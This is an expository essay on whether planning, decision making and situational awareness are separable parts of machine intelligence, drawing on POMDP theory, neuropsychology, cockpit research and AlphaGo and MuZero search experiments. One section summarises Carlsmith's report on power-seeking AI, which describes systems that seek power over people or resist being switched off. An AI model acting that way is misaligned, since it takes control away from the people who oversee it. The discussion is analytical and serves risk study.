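# Whether strategic thinking, decision making and awareness are separable components of machine intelligence

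## Planning, choice and awareness, and what it means to separate them

To pursue a goal, a person or computer program has to understand the current situation, work out where different actions would lead, and choose one. People often lump these abilities together as being smart, but psychology, aviation safety and artificial intelligence use separate names for them: situational awareness, planning and decision making. It is less clear whether they are separate parts of a machine's intelligence, which engineers could build and test, and a program could lose, one at a time, or one ability under several names.

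A driver on her way to the station uses awareness, planning and choice. She knows she is heading north on Mill Street. She works out that the first right turn is one-way against her, so she needs to take the next right and then a left at the church. When she reaches that next right, she takes it or misses it. If she has mistaken Mill Street for the street parallel to it, she will go the wrong way even if she plans a faultless route from where she thinks she is. If she has the street right but doesn't think beyond the first turn, she will end up facing a one-way sign. Even if she knows both the street and the route, she may still miss the turn because she drives straight on on working days.

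*Situational awareness* means holding accurate information about the current situation, which may include facts about oneself. *Strategic planning* means working out a sequence of actions by considering what each would lead to. *Choice*, or decision making, means selecting one of the available actions. Awareness in this sense is not consciousness. A navigation unit that has identified the right street is aware of its location, whether or not it feels anything. Researchers studying pilots have not always distinguished the two. In the conference collection *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (Garland and Endsley, 1995), Endsley's chapter cites a definition of situation awareness as "externally directed consciousness". Her preferred definition avoids equating awareness with consciousness, but it includes forecasting what will happen next, which the definitions above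 assign to planning.

Chess gives a sharper example. It is White's move. White has a king on g1, pawns on f2, g2 and h2, a queen on e4 and a rook on e1. Black has a king on g8, pawns on f7, g7, h7 and b7, and a rook on d8. White can force checkmate by moving the queen to e8 with check. The black rook has to capture it, and the white rook recaptures, leaving the black king no escape. A player who wrongly believes the h7 pawn is on h6 will reject this line because the king could then escape to h7. Her calculation is correct for the position she has in mind. Another player sees every piece correctly but stops calculating once the queen is gone. A third finds the mate but, in a hurry, takes the undefended pawn on b7 instead. A player can also choose the right move while wrong about where the pieces are. Someone who thinks the black rook is on d7 will also play queen to e8, expecting immediate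 checkmate.

### The formal picture

Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, set out the standard mathematical model of an agent that cannot see everything, the partially observable Markov decision process. It consists of:

- states s, the ways the world could be, and actions a;
- transition probabilities T(s, a, s′), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′;
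- rewards R(s, a), the immediate gain from taking action a in state s;
- observations o, with O(s′, a, o) the chance of observing o when action a has led to s′.

The transition probabilities are the agent's *world model*: information that predicts what state follows from a given state and action. Since the agent does not see the state, it keeps a *belief state* b, which gives each state s a probability b(s). After each action and observation it updates the belief:

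b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

In words, the agent spreads each state's probability over the states to which the action could have led, weights the results by how well they fit the observation, and rescales them to add up to one. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a corridor of four squares, numbered from west to east. Square 3 is the goal, and the other squares look alike. A robot begins with a probability of one third on each of squares 1, 2 and 4. It tries to move east, which works nine times in ten and otherwise takes it west; if a wall blocks it, it stays put. Before the robot observes its new square, the probabilities of the four squares are 0.067, 0.300, 0.333 and 0.300. It does not see the goal, so the probability of square 3 becomes zero, and rescaling gives 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After it tries to move east again and still does not see the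 goal, the probabilities are 0.10, 0.16, 0 and 0.74. The robot is now fairly confident that it is at the east end, although that square looks the same as squares 1 and 2.

The *value* V(s) of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there on, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ below one. When the state is known, the value of an action is

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) V(s′)

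Value iteration is one way to compute these numbers. It starts with V at zero everywhere, computes Q for every action in each state, takes the highest Q in each state as the new V, and repeats until the values hardly change. Each round extends the calculation one step further into the future. When the state is hidden, the same reasoning applies with the belief b in place of s. A *policy* is a rule that maps each situation to an action or to probabilities over actions, and the simplest policy picks the action with the highest Q.

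Awareness is the belief state, planning computes action values from a world model, and choice maps those values to an action. In chess the board is fully visible, so a program's belief state puts all its probability on one position, and awareness of the position takes almost no computation.

The belief state cleanly separates awareness from planning and choice. Kaelbling and colleagues divide their agent into a state estimator, which maintains the belief state b, and a policy, which acts on it. Once the agent has computed b correctly, nothing else in its history would help it act better. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (2024) adds that, given the agent's actions and observations, the belief state is the same whatever strategy chose the actions. Planning and choice can instead be separated in time, since the agent can finish planning before its first move and then act on the results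 without planning further.

But the separation is not complete. T appears in both formulas, so a wrong map spoils the estimate of where the agent is as well as the route. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* lists this dependence on a model as one of the limitations of belief states. Planning also affects awareness, because some actions are worth taking for what they reveal. A lost robot may do best to ask for directions, and the model treats actions that gather information and actions that change the world alike. QMDP, an approximate planning method, ignores the value of gathering information. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) describes it as treating everything as visible after the current step. A robot that plans this way has no reason to ask for directions, because its plan assumes it will know where it is after that step anyway.

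Planning programs have to take shortcuts. *Belief-State Engine* notes that exact planning over belief states is PSPACE-hard for a fixed number of steps, which makes large problems impractical to solve exactly, and undecidable for an unlimited number, which means no algorithm solves every case. Many programs rely instead on a *neural network*, a web of simple numerical units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between the units until the network's outputs are good. A *policy network* is a neural network that takes in a situation and gives a probability for each action. *Search* is an explicit procedure that tries out possible future moves before the program plays one. A program can combine search with a policy network or play straight from the policy network. If it plays straight from the network, only experiment can settle whether the network contains *look-ahead*, the use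 of information about future moves.

### Four senses of "separable"

Abilities are separable *in concept* if each can be defined without relying on the others. The evidence is a set of definitions, or a formal model, in which each ability has its own term. The model above very nearly provides this, except that the abilities share a world model. Published schemes for dividing an agent into parts offer other versions. The boundaries depend partly on how one chooses to draw them. Endsley, for example, includes forecasting in awareness.

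Strategic thinking, decision making and awareness are separable *in construction* if an engineer can build each as a module with its own inputs and outputs. The evidence would be a working system of this kind, and the strongest evidence would be one in which an engineer can replace one module without changing the others. Such a system would show that separation is possible, but not how a program trained as a single network works.

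Two abilities are separable *in performance* if one can be present, or fail, without the other, however the system was built. Showing this requires testing each ability separately and finding cases where the results diverge. Endsley reports a study of human error in aircraft accidents in which 26.6 percent of the cases involved a poor decision by a crew that appeared to have adequate awareness. Conversely, a disoriented crew at high altitude often comes to no harm, so she calls the link between awareness and performance probabilistic. The tests must be independent to avoid the circular reasoning that John Flach warns of in the same volume, in which observers infer a loss of awareness from a pilot's failure to respond and then cite that loss as the cause of the failure. There may also be a limit to how far abilities can diverge, since one theorem shows that a world model can be derived from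 sufficiently general competence.

Finally, abilities are separable *across systems* if they vary independently from one system to another, so that a tester could infer little about how well a program reads its situation from how well it plans. Testing this requires statistical evidence from many systems. A strong correlation would count against separability in this sense only, because larger training budgets might raise distinct abilities all at once.

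### Dissociation and double dissociation

Neuropsychologists, who study how brain injuries affect the mind, use the term *dissociation* for a case in which one ability is intact while another is weak or absent. A dissociation does not by itself show that the two abilities have separate machinery. Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, repeats a counterexample from the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice in which a patient can read common words but not rare ones. This does not mean the brain has one system for common words and another for rare ones. Rare words are harder, so a single weakened system fails on them first. Similarly, a language model may be able to describe a chess position but not find a five-move combination because the second task is harder.

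In 1955 Hans-Lukas Teuber proposed a remedy, which was to find a second patient with the opposite pattern. Together the two patients form a *double dissociation*. The standard example comes from memory research. After surgery on both temporal lobes, the patient HM could repeat six digits but could not commit new events to long-term memory. This fitted the dominant theory of the 1960s, in which memories pass through the short-term store to reach the long-term one, because HM would have lost only the last stage. Then Elizabeth Warrington and Shallice described KF, who could recall only the first of two digits but learned new material normally. The dominant theory implied that KF should have had trouble learning, so the evidence shifted toward a theory with a separate route into long-term memory.

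*A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* gives a version of the short proof behind this reasoning. Suppose that two tasks depend on a single resource, and that having more of it never lowers the score on either. If patient A beats patient B on task I, A must have more of the resource, so A cannot do worse than B on task II. If A does do worse, the two tasks cannot depend on a single resource of this kind.

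This works only if we compare the patients with each other on each task. Davies, following Shallice, shows why comparing each patient's own scores across the two tasks is not enough. Suppose performance on task I holds up under mild damage but collapses under severe damage, while performance on task II declines steadily. A mildly injured patient can then do better on task I than on task II, and a severely injured patient can do better on task II than on task I, even though both have damage to the same single system. Bocchi, Palmiero and colleagues (2020), in *Travel Planning Ability in Right Brain-Damaged Patients*, report two stroke patients who each did better than the other on one of two tasks. One task was to plan a route across a floor grid around remembered obstacles, and the other was to rearrange beads on pegs in a limited number of moves.

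| | Route task (maximum 9) | Bead task (maximum 48) |
|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 | 9 | 24 |
| Patient 2 | 2 | 46 |
| Mean of ten controls | 5.1 | 36.5 |

Both tasks test planning. Patient 1's deficit on the beads was only borderline significant against such a small control group, but if the result holds up, there may be more than one kind of planning.

Even a proper double dissociation does not establish separate systems. Chater (2003), in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, imagines one person who is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts, and another with the opposite allergy. The same digestive system handles both foods, apart from some small chemical difference. Backup strategies can also make one system look like two. A person with an injured right hand can't write on a blackboard but can still pick fruit with the left. A person with injured legs can't pick fruit but can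 write from a chair. Healthy people use their right hand and legs for both tasks. Davies concludes that a double dissociation supports separate components only if they are the best available explanation, and that a better one may turn up.

The human evidence that these abilities are separable is suggestive but rather thin. Some patients with frontal lobe damage can describe a sensible course of action and then fail to carry it out. One patient, an accountant known as EVR, kept an IQ above 130 after surgery but took hours over simple daily tasks. Newstead, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *The Paradox of the Frontal Lobe Paradox*, searched for the research behind this "knowing-doing dissociation" and found 28 relevant documents. These included only seven case studies, six of them from before 2000, and several of the newer papers mostly cited one another. Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1998),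 in *Dissociation Of Working Memory from Decision Making within the Human Prefrontal Cortex*, link one frontal region to decision making independently of any direct role in working memory, the short-term store that keeps information ready for use. But decision making may depend on working memory even if working memory doesn't depend on decision making. According to *Working Memory in the Processing of the Iowa Gambling Task*, the same researchers have argued that choice can fail while working memory is sound, but that poor working memory can also impair choice. This would be expected if choice draws on the other abilities.

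### Lesions and measurements in machines

Researchers can remove or disable one part of a program to see what performance is lost, a method called *ablation*. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) treats the known absence of a component in a model as equivalent to a lesion, with the advantage that it is exact and reproducible. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) deliberately damages different components of language models. Damaging the feed-forward layers, which process each position in a text separately, led to vague or formulaic output that drifted from the prompt. Damaging the attention layers, which relate the positions to one another, produced different symptoms.

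Chater's objection also applies to machines, since *Systemic neuropsychology* (2026) notes that double dissociations can also arise in networks with no separate modules. Davies lists two further assumptions behind the study of patients, and both may fail for programs. The first is that damage removes some components and leaves the others working as before. This is reasonable for a network with a part switched off, but not for one retrained afterward, because the remaining parts can take over the lost work. The second is that all healthy brains share one layout. Two networks with different designs or training may not, so a dissociation between two programs is weaker evidence than one within a single program.

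A *probe* is a small model trained to read a given fact, such as the location of a chess piece, from a network's internal activity. It can test awareness without relying on the program's actions, which avoids Flach's circle, but the network does not necessarily use a fact that a probe can read. The usual measure of overall strength in games is the *Elo rating*, which turns results into points. A player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect about 76 percent of the available score, and one rated 400 points above can expect about 91 percent. If a program loses 200 points when its search is switched off, the search contributed to its strength, but the rating alone does not show whether the remaining strength comes from good choice or from planning inside the network.

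## Proposals for dividing an agent into parts

The formal model has separate terms for awareness, planning and choice. People who worry about dangerous AI, design cockpits or test language models have divided agents in other ways to suit their work. Most include a part called awareness, though they disagree about what belongs in it, and few separate planning from choice.

### Carlsmith's three properties

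Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report from the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, describes the kind of AI system that might take power away from people. It would have three properties:

- *advanced capability*: it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion;
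- *agentic planning*: it has objectives, uses models of the world to work out how to achieve them, and acts on the resulting plans;
- *strategic awareness*: the models behind its plans can predict fairly accurately what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and the real world.

As a rough test of strategic awareness, Carlsmith suggests asking whether a system's models could predict, about as well as a person could, what would happen if the system had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. None of the definitions requires a particular algorithm. A system counts as a planner if it works enough like one that uses a model to pick actions that lead to good outcomes for an observer to predict its behavior on that basis, which excludes thermostats and forest fires.

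AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, meets Carlsmith's condition for agentic planning, as does MuZero, which learns its own model of each game it plays. But AlphaGo has no strategic awareness, because its model of the world covers only the Go board. Carlsmith tentatively puts self-driving cars in the same group, since as he understands them they combine route planning on a sparse map with short-range predictions of traffic. He is unsure about AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the war game StarCraft, which carries out complex strategies over long periods but may or may not represent the long-term consequences of its actions.

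A text predictor such as OpenAI's GPT-3 may write a good business plan when given the opening words of "an excellent business plan". Carlsmith does not count this as agentic planning, because the system does not use the plan to choose its own actions in pursuit of its own objectives. The system might still do some planning as it generates text, but the text would not necessarily show it. Similarly, the system's information about power counts as strategic awareness only if the system uses it to plan, however extensive that information is.

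Carlsmith defines strategic awareness as a feature of a planner's models, so a system cannot have it without planning. A system can plan without strategic awareness, as AlphaGo does. No experiment could therefore find a double dissociation, in which each ability occurs without the other. Under the broader notion of situational awareness, a text predictor that knew a great deal about the world but did not plan would have awareness without planning. Carlsmith also treats choice as part of planning, since an agentic planner has to act on its plans.

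He gives three reasons to expect developers to end up with both planning and strategic awareness in their systems. He finds usefulness the most persuasive. Selling a product or running a good experiment means choosing actions for their likely results, often in unfamiliar conditions with little room for trial and error. Understanding the situation, including what other people are doing, also helps. Even a system that only answers questions might do better if it planned what data to gather and which lines of reasoning to follow.

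The available techniques may also favor combining these properties. The most efficient way to build a system that learns new tasks from very little data might be to train a general planner with a broad picture of the world, then adapt it to each task. Training on huge collections of internet text also makes it hard to keep a system ignorant of its strategic situation. Finally, the properties could arise as byproducts of training. A system optimized hard enough to predict text might develop internal planning that its designers did not intend and could not detect, or it might work out strategically important facts from information that seemed harmless.

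These arguments concern what developers will want and what training will produce, so they bear mainly on whether the abilities vary independently across systems. They do not show that planning and awareness are the same thing.

Carlsmith has his own doubts, since translation and protein classification seem to need neither property, at least at the level machines had reached in 2021, and specialized systems may need less of both. He also distrusts arguments of the form "task X requires capability Y". People plan when they write complex code or play StarCraft, but it was unclear whether GPT-3-like systems or AlphaStar did. Self-driving cars managed with little of the broad understanding of events that driving seems to require. He has the impression that inferring machine abilities from human methods has a poor track record. If he is right, good performance on a task that people do by planning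 is weak evidence that a program plans.

A system can also plan even if none of its parts does. Carlsmith imagines a company that wants to automate its chief executive's long-term planning. One program predicts how a plan would affect long-term earnings, and another generates plans that the first predicts will do well. A third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth breaks the plan into tasks for further programs. The system as a whole is trying to raise earnings within the law, although no single program is. People could do some of these jobs, but Carlsmith thinks there may be pressure to replace them once they slow the rest down.

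The chief executive example comes close to separability in construction, but it divides planning into smaller tasks without separating out awareness. None of the four programs is dedicated to tracking the company's current state. The earnings predictor needs that information to make its forecasts, so awareness is mixed in with prediction.

### Splitting an agent between systems

*Decomposing Agency* (owencb, 2024), an essay published on the forum LessWrong on July 11, questions the assumption that future AI agents will be indivisible units, as people are. It divides an agent into four features. For someone making tea, the *goal* is a cup of tea. Her *implementation capacity* is her ability to act, with hands and legs. Her *situational awareness* is her understanding of the parts of the world that matter to the goal, such as where the kettle is. Her *planning capacity* is her ability to choose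 actions that further the goal, such as going downstairs and putting the kettle on.

Two people or systems can share these features out in several ways:

- A *planning advisor* supplies only planning. The client describes the situation and the goal, and the advisor suggests what to do, as a coach or a chatbot might.
- A *planning oracle* supplies awareness as well. A doctor runs tests, makes a diagnosis and prescribes treatment, and the patient, who wants to get better, takes the pills at home.
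- An *agentic tool* carries out a task and works out the details. A web designer deals with problems as they come up, using local knowledge of the job, without knowing all the reasons the client wanted a website.

When GPT-3 writes a business plan, it acts as a planning advisor. It has planning capacity in owencb's sense but does no agentic planning in Carlsmith's, because the two define planning differently. owencb treats planning capacity as a function that takes a goal and a description of a situation and returns a description of an action, whereas Carlsmith requires the planner to have the objective and act on it. owencb's function is easier to build and test as a separate part, but it blurs planning and choice, since owencb's essay defines planning capacity as an ability to choose. A client who hears a coach's advice and ignores it has made a choice that none of the essay's four features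 quite covers.

The human examples show that people can divide up the roles, but not that the abilities are separate inside anyone's head, because a coach has goals and awareness of her own and sets some of them aside at work. This does not refute the essay, which claims only that agents with cleanly separated features are possible and allows that in a unitary agent the features may be an "intertwined mess". CICERO, Meta's program for the negotiation game Diplomacy, is an existing system with separate parts.

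A commenter on *Decomposing Agency* replied that the features depend on one another more than the diagrams suggest. An agent often makes plans to improve its awareness, like the lost robot that asks for directions. What it needs to know also depends on its goals, as when the tea-maker checks the fridge for milk only because she takes milk. The commenter thought the parts could still sit in separate subsystems, but expected parts that had developed together to work better than an arbitrary mix, although it was hard to say how much better.

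Dividing an agent also means moving information between its parts, and details can be lost on the way. A planning advisor knows only what the client tells it, and the client may not realize which details matter. If she doesn't mention that the kettle is broken, even a good planner will tell her to switch it on. One author conceded in the comments that the essay had glossed over perception. What people see has already passed through several layers of interpretation, perhaps because this is faster than keeping observation and understanding separate. About a year later, an author wrote that the essay had raised many more questions than it answered.

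### Awareness and decision in the cockpit

Human factors research, the study of how people work with machines, also separates pilots' awareness from their decisions. In Endsley's 1995 model, situation awareness has three levels: perception, comprehension and projection. For example, a pilot sees a light outside the window, understands that it belongs to an aircraft at the same altitude, and expects the two aircraft to meet in about two minutes. Deciding what to do and doing it are separate stages. According to *What Is an Intelligent System?* (Molina, 2026), Endsley had already listed decision and the performance of actions separately from awareness in 1990.

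Human Factors 101's *Situation awareness* quotes a passage from her 1995 paper that adds a distinction between awareness, which is a state of knowledge, and situation assessment, the process of reaching it. In the formal model, awareness is the belief state and assessment is the rule that updates it. Two pilots can therefore have the same awareness after looking at different instruments, and a test of what they know will not reveal how they came to know it.

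Maintaining awareness takes effort, however. Before Endsley's 1995 paper, Adams and Pew argued in *Situational Awareness in the Commercial Aircraft Cockpit* that it competes with the task in hand for mental resources. They were writing about cockpits with hundreds of gauges and other instruments. A pilot who is busy working out how to avoid a storm may stop checking the fuel. Her planning would then have reduced her awareness, even though the two are conceptually distinct. This is a problem for separability in performance, at least when attention is limited. Planning and awareness could still be separate components, just as two programs that share a processor can slow each other down and still be separate programs.

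The circular reasoning Flach warns about is a measurement problem that independent tests can address. Projection is harder to deal with because it overlaps with planning. To expect a collision in two minutes, the pilot has to predict where both aircraft will go if she holds her course. To plan, she predicts where they will go if she climbs or turns. Both predictions can come from the same world model, but planning compares several possible actions, while projection may follow only the current one. If the pilot misjudges how fast aircraft approach each other, both her projection and her plan will be wrong, and it would be arbitrary to call this a failure of awareness alone.

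### Where engineers and AI researchers draw the lines

Molina, writing for systems engineers, divides an intelligent system's work into perceiving, assessing the situation, deciding and executing. This resembles Endsley's scheme, but Molina's assessment stage does more. It can include working out a situation's causes and likely consequences and rating how favorable it is. In the formal model, the agent computes the value of a state when it plans. A chess program that identifies every piece correctly but rates a lost position as winning would have an assessment failure under Molina's scheme and a planning failure under the formal model.

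Molina also notes that AI researchers use "world model" to mean either a record of how things are now, which belongs to awareness, or a predictor of what an action would change, which planning needs. He calls his four-step cycle an idealization, because some systems skip a step and others go back to replan after an error. The four functions share a memory, so an error there can affect all of them.

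Writers on AI risk often use "situational awareness" in a narrower sense. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) uses it to mean an AI system's knowledge that it is an AI system and of whether it is in training or in use. The review lists goal-directedness, the consistent pursuit of goals over long periods, as a separate condition. A Go program can represent the board perfectly without having situational awareness in this sense, and a chatbot that knows the public is using it can still be wrong about which city its user is in.

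*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) puts more emphasis on choice. It starts from decision theory and describes agency as "fundamentally about choice". On this view, agency comes in degrees, and a system that can take more actions faces more choices and harder ones. Choice is still not independent, because a rational agent in decision theory chooses based on its beliefs about the world.

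The most detailed recent scheme comes from Google DeepMind. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) lists ten faculties that a generally intelligent system should have. Eight are basic: perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

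Neither awareness nor decision making is on the list. Perception covers understanding what is happening in a scene, memory covers remembering where things were, and metacognition covers knowing one's own limits. Planning is one of six executive functions, and two others cover parts of choice. Conflict resolution includes selecting among competing responses, and inhibitory control includes holding back a habit in favor of a better action. The driver who misses her turn because she drives straight ahead there every working day has a problem with inhibitory control. Of these schemes, only this one clearly separates planning from parts of choice, although it keeps them all under executive functions.

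Burnell and colleagues leave willingness to take risks, another part of choice, out of the taxonomy. They treat it as a propensity, something a system tends to do rather than something it can do. A poker program that bets too much may have miscalculated the odds, or it may have calculated them correctly but tend to take risks. A tester could not tell which from a single score for the quality of its decisions.

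The taxonomy covers what a system can do but not how it does it. Burnell and colleagues propose giving each system private tests of each faculty, giving the same tests to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and calculating the percentage of those adults the system outperforms. This would produce a profile of the system's strengths and weaknesses. A profile with strong planning and weak perception would be a dissociation, provided that the tests isolated the two faculties. Profiles from many systems could show whether those that score higher on one faculty also tend to score higher on the others. But the profiles in the paper are hypothetical, and Burnell and colleagues say that good tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

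They also expect the faculties to overlap. Learning and memory, for example, are hard to test separately, but some failures involve only one of them. A system that recalls old facts but cannot take in new ones has a learning problem, while one that takes in facts and later loses them has a memory problem.

Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including any built-in tools, because outsiders often cannot see or separate its components. They acknowledge that tools can spoil a test. If a system can search the internet during a history quiz, the quiz no longer measures its memory. A language model that sends every route question to a navigation program would score well on route planning even if it could not plan a route itself. A high score would show that the system had the ability, but not which part supplied it.

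Every scheme offers some separation in concept, but evidence for the other three senses is much thinner.

| Proposal | Parts | In concept | In construction | In performance | Across systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Advanced capability, agentic planning, strategic awareness | Partly: strategic awareness presupposes planning | Imagined example, which divides up planning | One direction: AlphaGo plans without strategic awareness | Reasons to expect planning and awareness together, with doubts |
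| owencb | Goals, implementation, awareness, planning | Yes, but planning includes choice | Yes, with people in separate roles as the main examples | No tests | No data |
| Endsley | Awareness, decision, performance of actions | Yes, but awareness includes forecasting | Outside the model's scope | Some evidence from aircraft accidents | No data on machines |
| Molina | Perceiving, assessing, deciding, executing | Yes, but assessment includes valuing | Yes, with a shared memory | No tests | No data |
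| Burnell and colleagues | Ten faculties, with planning under executive functions | Partly: the faculties overlap | Left open | Proposed tests, no results | Proposed profiles, no results |

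## Planning by explicit search in Go, chess and Atari programs

Programs that plan by explicit search allow a more direct test of separability than the schemes above, because the search is separate code that a programmer can switch off, shorten or replace. The best-known examples come from DeepMind. In March 2016 AlphaGo won four of five games of Go against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. In Go, two players place stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely by playing against itself, won all 100 games against the version that had beaten Lee. AlphaZero then applied almost the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls it surprising that one architecture could play all three games.

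### How the programs choose a move

AlphaGo Zero, as described by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, has a single neural network with two outputs. For any position, it gives a probability P for each possible move and a value between −1 and 1, which estimates who will win. Tree search then checks these initial estimates by exploring possible continuations. Each *simulation* has three steps:

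1. Starting from the current position, the program follows the highest-scoring move at each step until it reaches a position it has not yet examined.
2. The network evaluates that position once, giving move probabilities and a value.
3. The program goes back along the path. For each move on it, the program adds one to the visit count N and updates Q, the average value of the positions reached through that move.

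After 1,600 simulations, which took about 0.4 seconds, the program plays the move with the most visits. The score in the first step is

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √(total visits) / (1 + N(s, a))

where the total covers all moves from position s, and the constant c sets how much the program explores. The second term is large for moves that have a high probability but few visits. It shrinks as the visits accumulate, leaving Q to decide.

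Suppose that c is 1, that only two moves are available, and that the program has made 16 visits. Move A has a probability of 0.8, 15 visits and an average value of 0.10. Move B has a probability of 0.2, one visit and an average value of 0.30. Their scores are:

- Move A: 0.10 + 0.8 × 4 / 16 = 0.30
- Move B: 0.30 + 0.2 × 4 / 2 = 0.70

The next simulation therefore tries B, although the network initially favored A by four to one. If the program stopped now, it would still play A, because it chooses the move with the most visits and A has 15 to B's one. If the averages stayed the same, the next 14 simulations would all go to B, and three simulations later B would lead by 17 visits to 16.

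Awareness, planning and choice are easy to identify in this design. Awareness is the network's input, which consists of the current position, the seven before it, and whose turn it is. The program needs the earlier positions because Go forbids repeating a position, so the current stones alone do not determine which moves are legal. Planning is the search, which uses the rules of Go as a perfect world model. Choice is a one-line rule that the program applies after the search.

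DeepMind used two versions of that rule. In tests, the program played the most-visited move. For the first 30 moves of each training game, it picked moves at random in proportion to their visits, to vary the games. The search was the same in both cases, apart from some noise in the starting probabilities. The choice of which move to play can therefore be built separately from planning. Planning still requires a kind of choice, though, because each simulation must select moves to consider as it works its way down the tree.

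The search also trains the network. After games of self-play, DeepMind adjusted the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σₐ π(a) log p(a)

plus a small penalty on large connection strengths. Here z is the result of the game (1 or −1), v is the network's value, p(a) is its probability for move a, and π(a) is the share of visits that the search gave to a. The first term falls as the value approaches the result, and the second falls as the probabilities approach the visit shares. The network thus learns to guess in one step what 1,600 simulations would have concluded. Better guesses make the next round of searching stronger.

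### Switching off the search

Silver and colleagues also tested the trained network alone, playing whichever move had the highest probability. It reached an Elo rating of 3,055, against 5,185 for the full program with five seconds per move. Taken literally, that 2,130-point gap means the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. Yet even without search, the network was only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, the version that had beaten the European champion Fan Hui two years earlier, in October 2015, while searching on 176 graphics processors.

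In chess the loss looked smaller. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, ran a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's design. Each program played in three ways:

| Program | Most probable move | Best value one move ahead | 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
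| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

In the middle column, the program still plans one step ahead, since it works out where each legal move leads and plays the one that gives the best position. The rating losses in the two games are not directly comparable, because these ratings come from a different pool of players than DeepMind's Go ratings and the searches were short.

A better network can partly make up for less search. Leela, looking only one move ahead, came within 52 points of AlphaZero running 400 simulations. AlphaZero had similarly beaten Stockfish, then a leading conventional chess engine, while examining 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017).

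These tests remove the search only during play. The networks had already trained on the results of many searches, so the lost points measure only what searching during play adds, which is less than the full contribution of planning.

### What MuZero's model represents

AlphaZero needs the rules of a game to work out what position follows a move. MuZero learns a substitute for them. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built it from three functions. The first turns recent observations, such as a Go board or frames from an Atari video game, into a set of numbers called a hidden state. The second predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward from a hidden state and an imagined action. The third gives move probabilities and a value for a hidden state, as AlphaZero's network does for a position. The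 search then runs through hidden states instead of positions. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go without being given the rules, and set a new record across 57 Atari games.

The hidden state doesn't have to reproduce the screen or match the true state of the game, because in training the developers ran the model five steps ahead and corrected only its predictions of rewards, values and moves. If the background color never affects the score, the model can leave it out. MuZero's awareness of the game therefore centers on what helps it predict results.

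Schrittwieser and colleagues considered this an advantage. They argued that if an agent learns its representation of the world, its model and its plans separately, it cannot shape the representation or model to suit the planning, and errors in the model may build up as the agent looks further ahead. This is a practical argument against building the parts separately, but AlphaGo Zero's separate parts worked very well because its designers could supply a perfect model.

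In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested MuZero's learned model on a pole-balancing task, a simulated moon landing and the Atari game Breakout. The model predicted rewards accurately over one or two steps, but its errors grew as it looked further ahead. Among all possible sequences of four or eight actions, those the agent was least likely to take tended to have the largest errors. In pole balancing and the moon landing, models from early in training were also inaccurate when used to evaluate the better policies that the same agents learned later.

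The researchers then gave every action an equal starting probability, so that the agent's policy no longer guided the search. To isolate the model, they also replaced the value network with random continuations. Searching with the learned model still worked to some extent in pole balancing, but it failed completely in the other two tasks. The policy normally keeps MuZero's search close to actions for which the model is accurate, and MuZero would plan badly if the search moved away from them. An engineer therefore could not expect the model to work in a planner that favours different actions.

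### When MuZero benefits from searching

MuZero uses search to produce the targets that its network learns to match, to select actions during training, and to select actions in the final test. In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) trained versions of MuZero that used search for only some of these purposes. They used eight tasks: controlling three simulated bodies, playing two Atari games and a simplified Pac-Man, solving the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and playing Go on a 9-by-9 board. In the table, 0 is the score of an untrained network and 100 is the score of full MuZero.

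| Version | Use of multi-step search | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| One-Step | None | 46.7 |
| Learn | Training targets | 68.5 |
| Data | Actions during training | 66.7 |
| Learn+Data | Both uses in training | 90.3 |
| Full MuZero | Both uses in training, and the final test | 100 |

Searching during the final test added less than ten points overall. It helped most in Go and in Acrobot, where the agent must swing up a two-jointed pendulum. Without multi-step search in training, the median score fell by more than half, even though the One-Step version still used its model to look one step ahead. Limiting search during training to two steps gave reasonable results even in Sokoban and Go, and too many simulations made performance worse in many tasks.

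Schrittwieser and colleagues had found a similar difference between games. More search helped considerably in Go, but in Atari the gains were small and leveled off at around 100 simulations. AlphaGo Zero's large drop in playing strength without search is therefore a poor guide to other tasks, since in many of them a trained network can act almost as well without further search.

Hamrick and colleagues also replaced individual parts of trained agents. This comes close to the strongest test of separability in construction. Replacing the learned model with a perfect simulator raised scores by a median of about two percentage points. Scores in Ms. Pacman more than doubled, but partly because the simulator revealed hidden information, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible.

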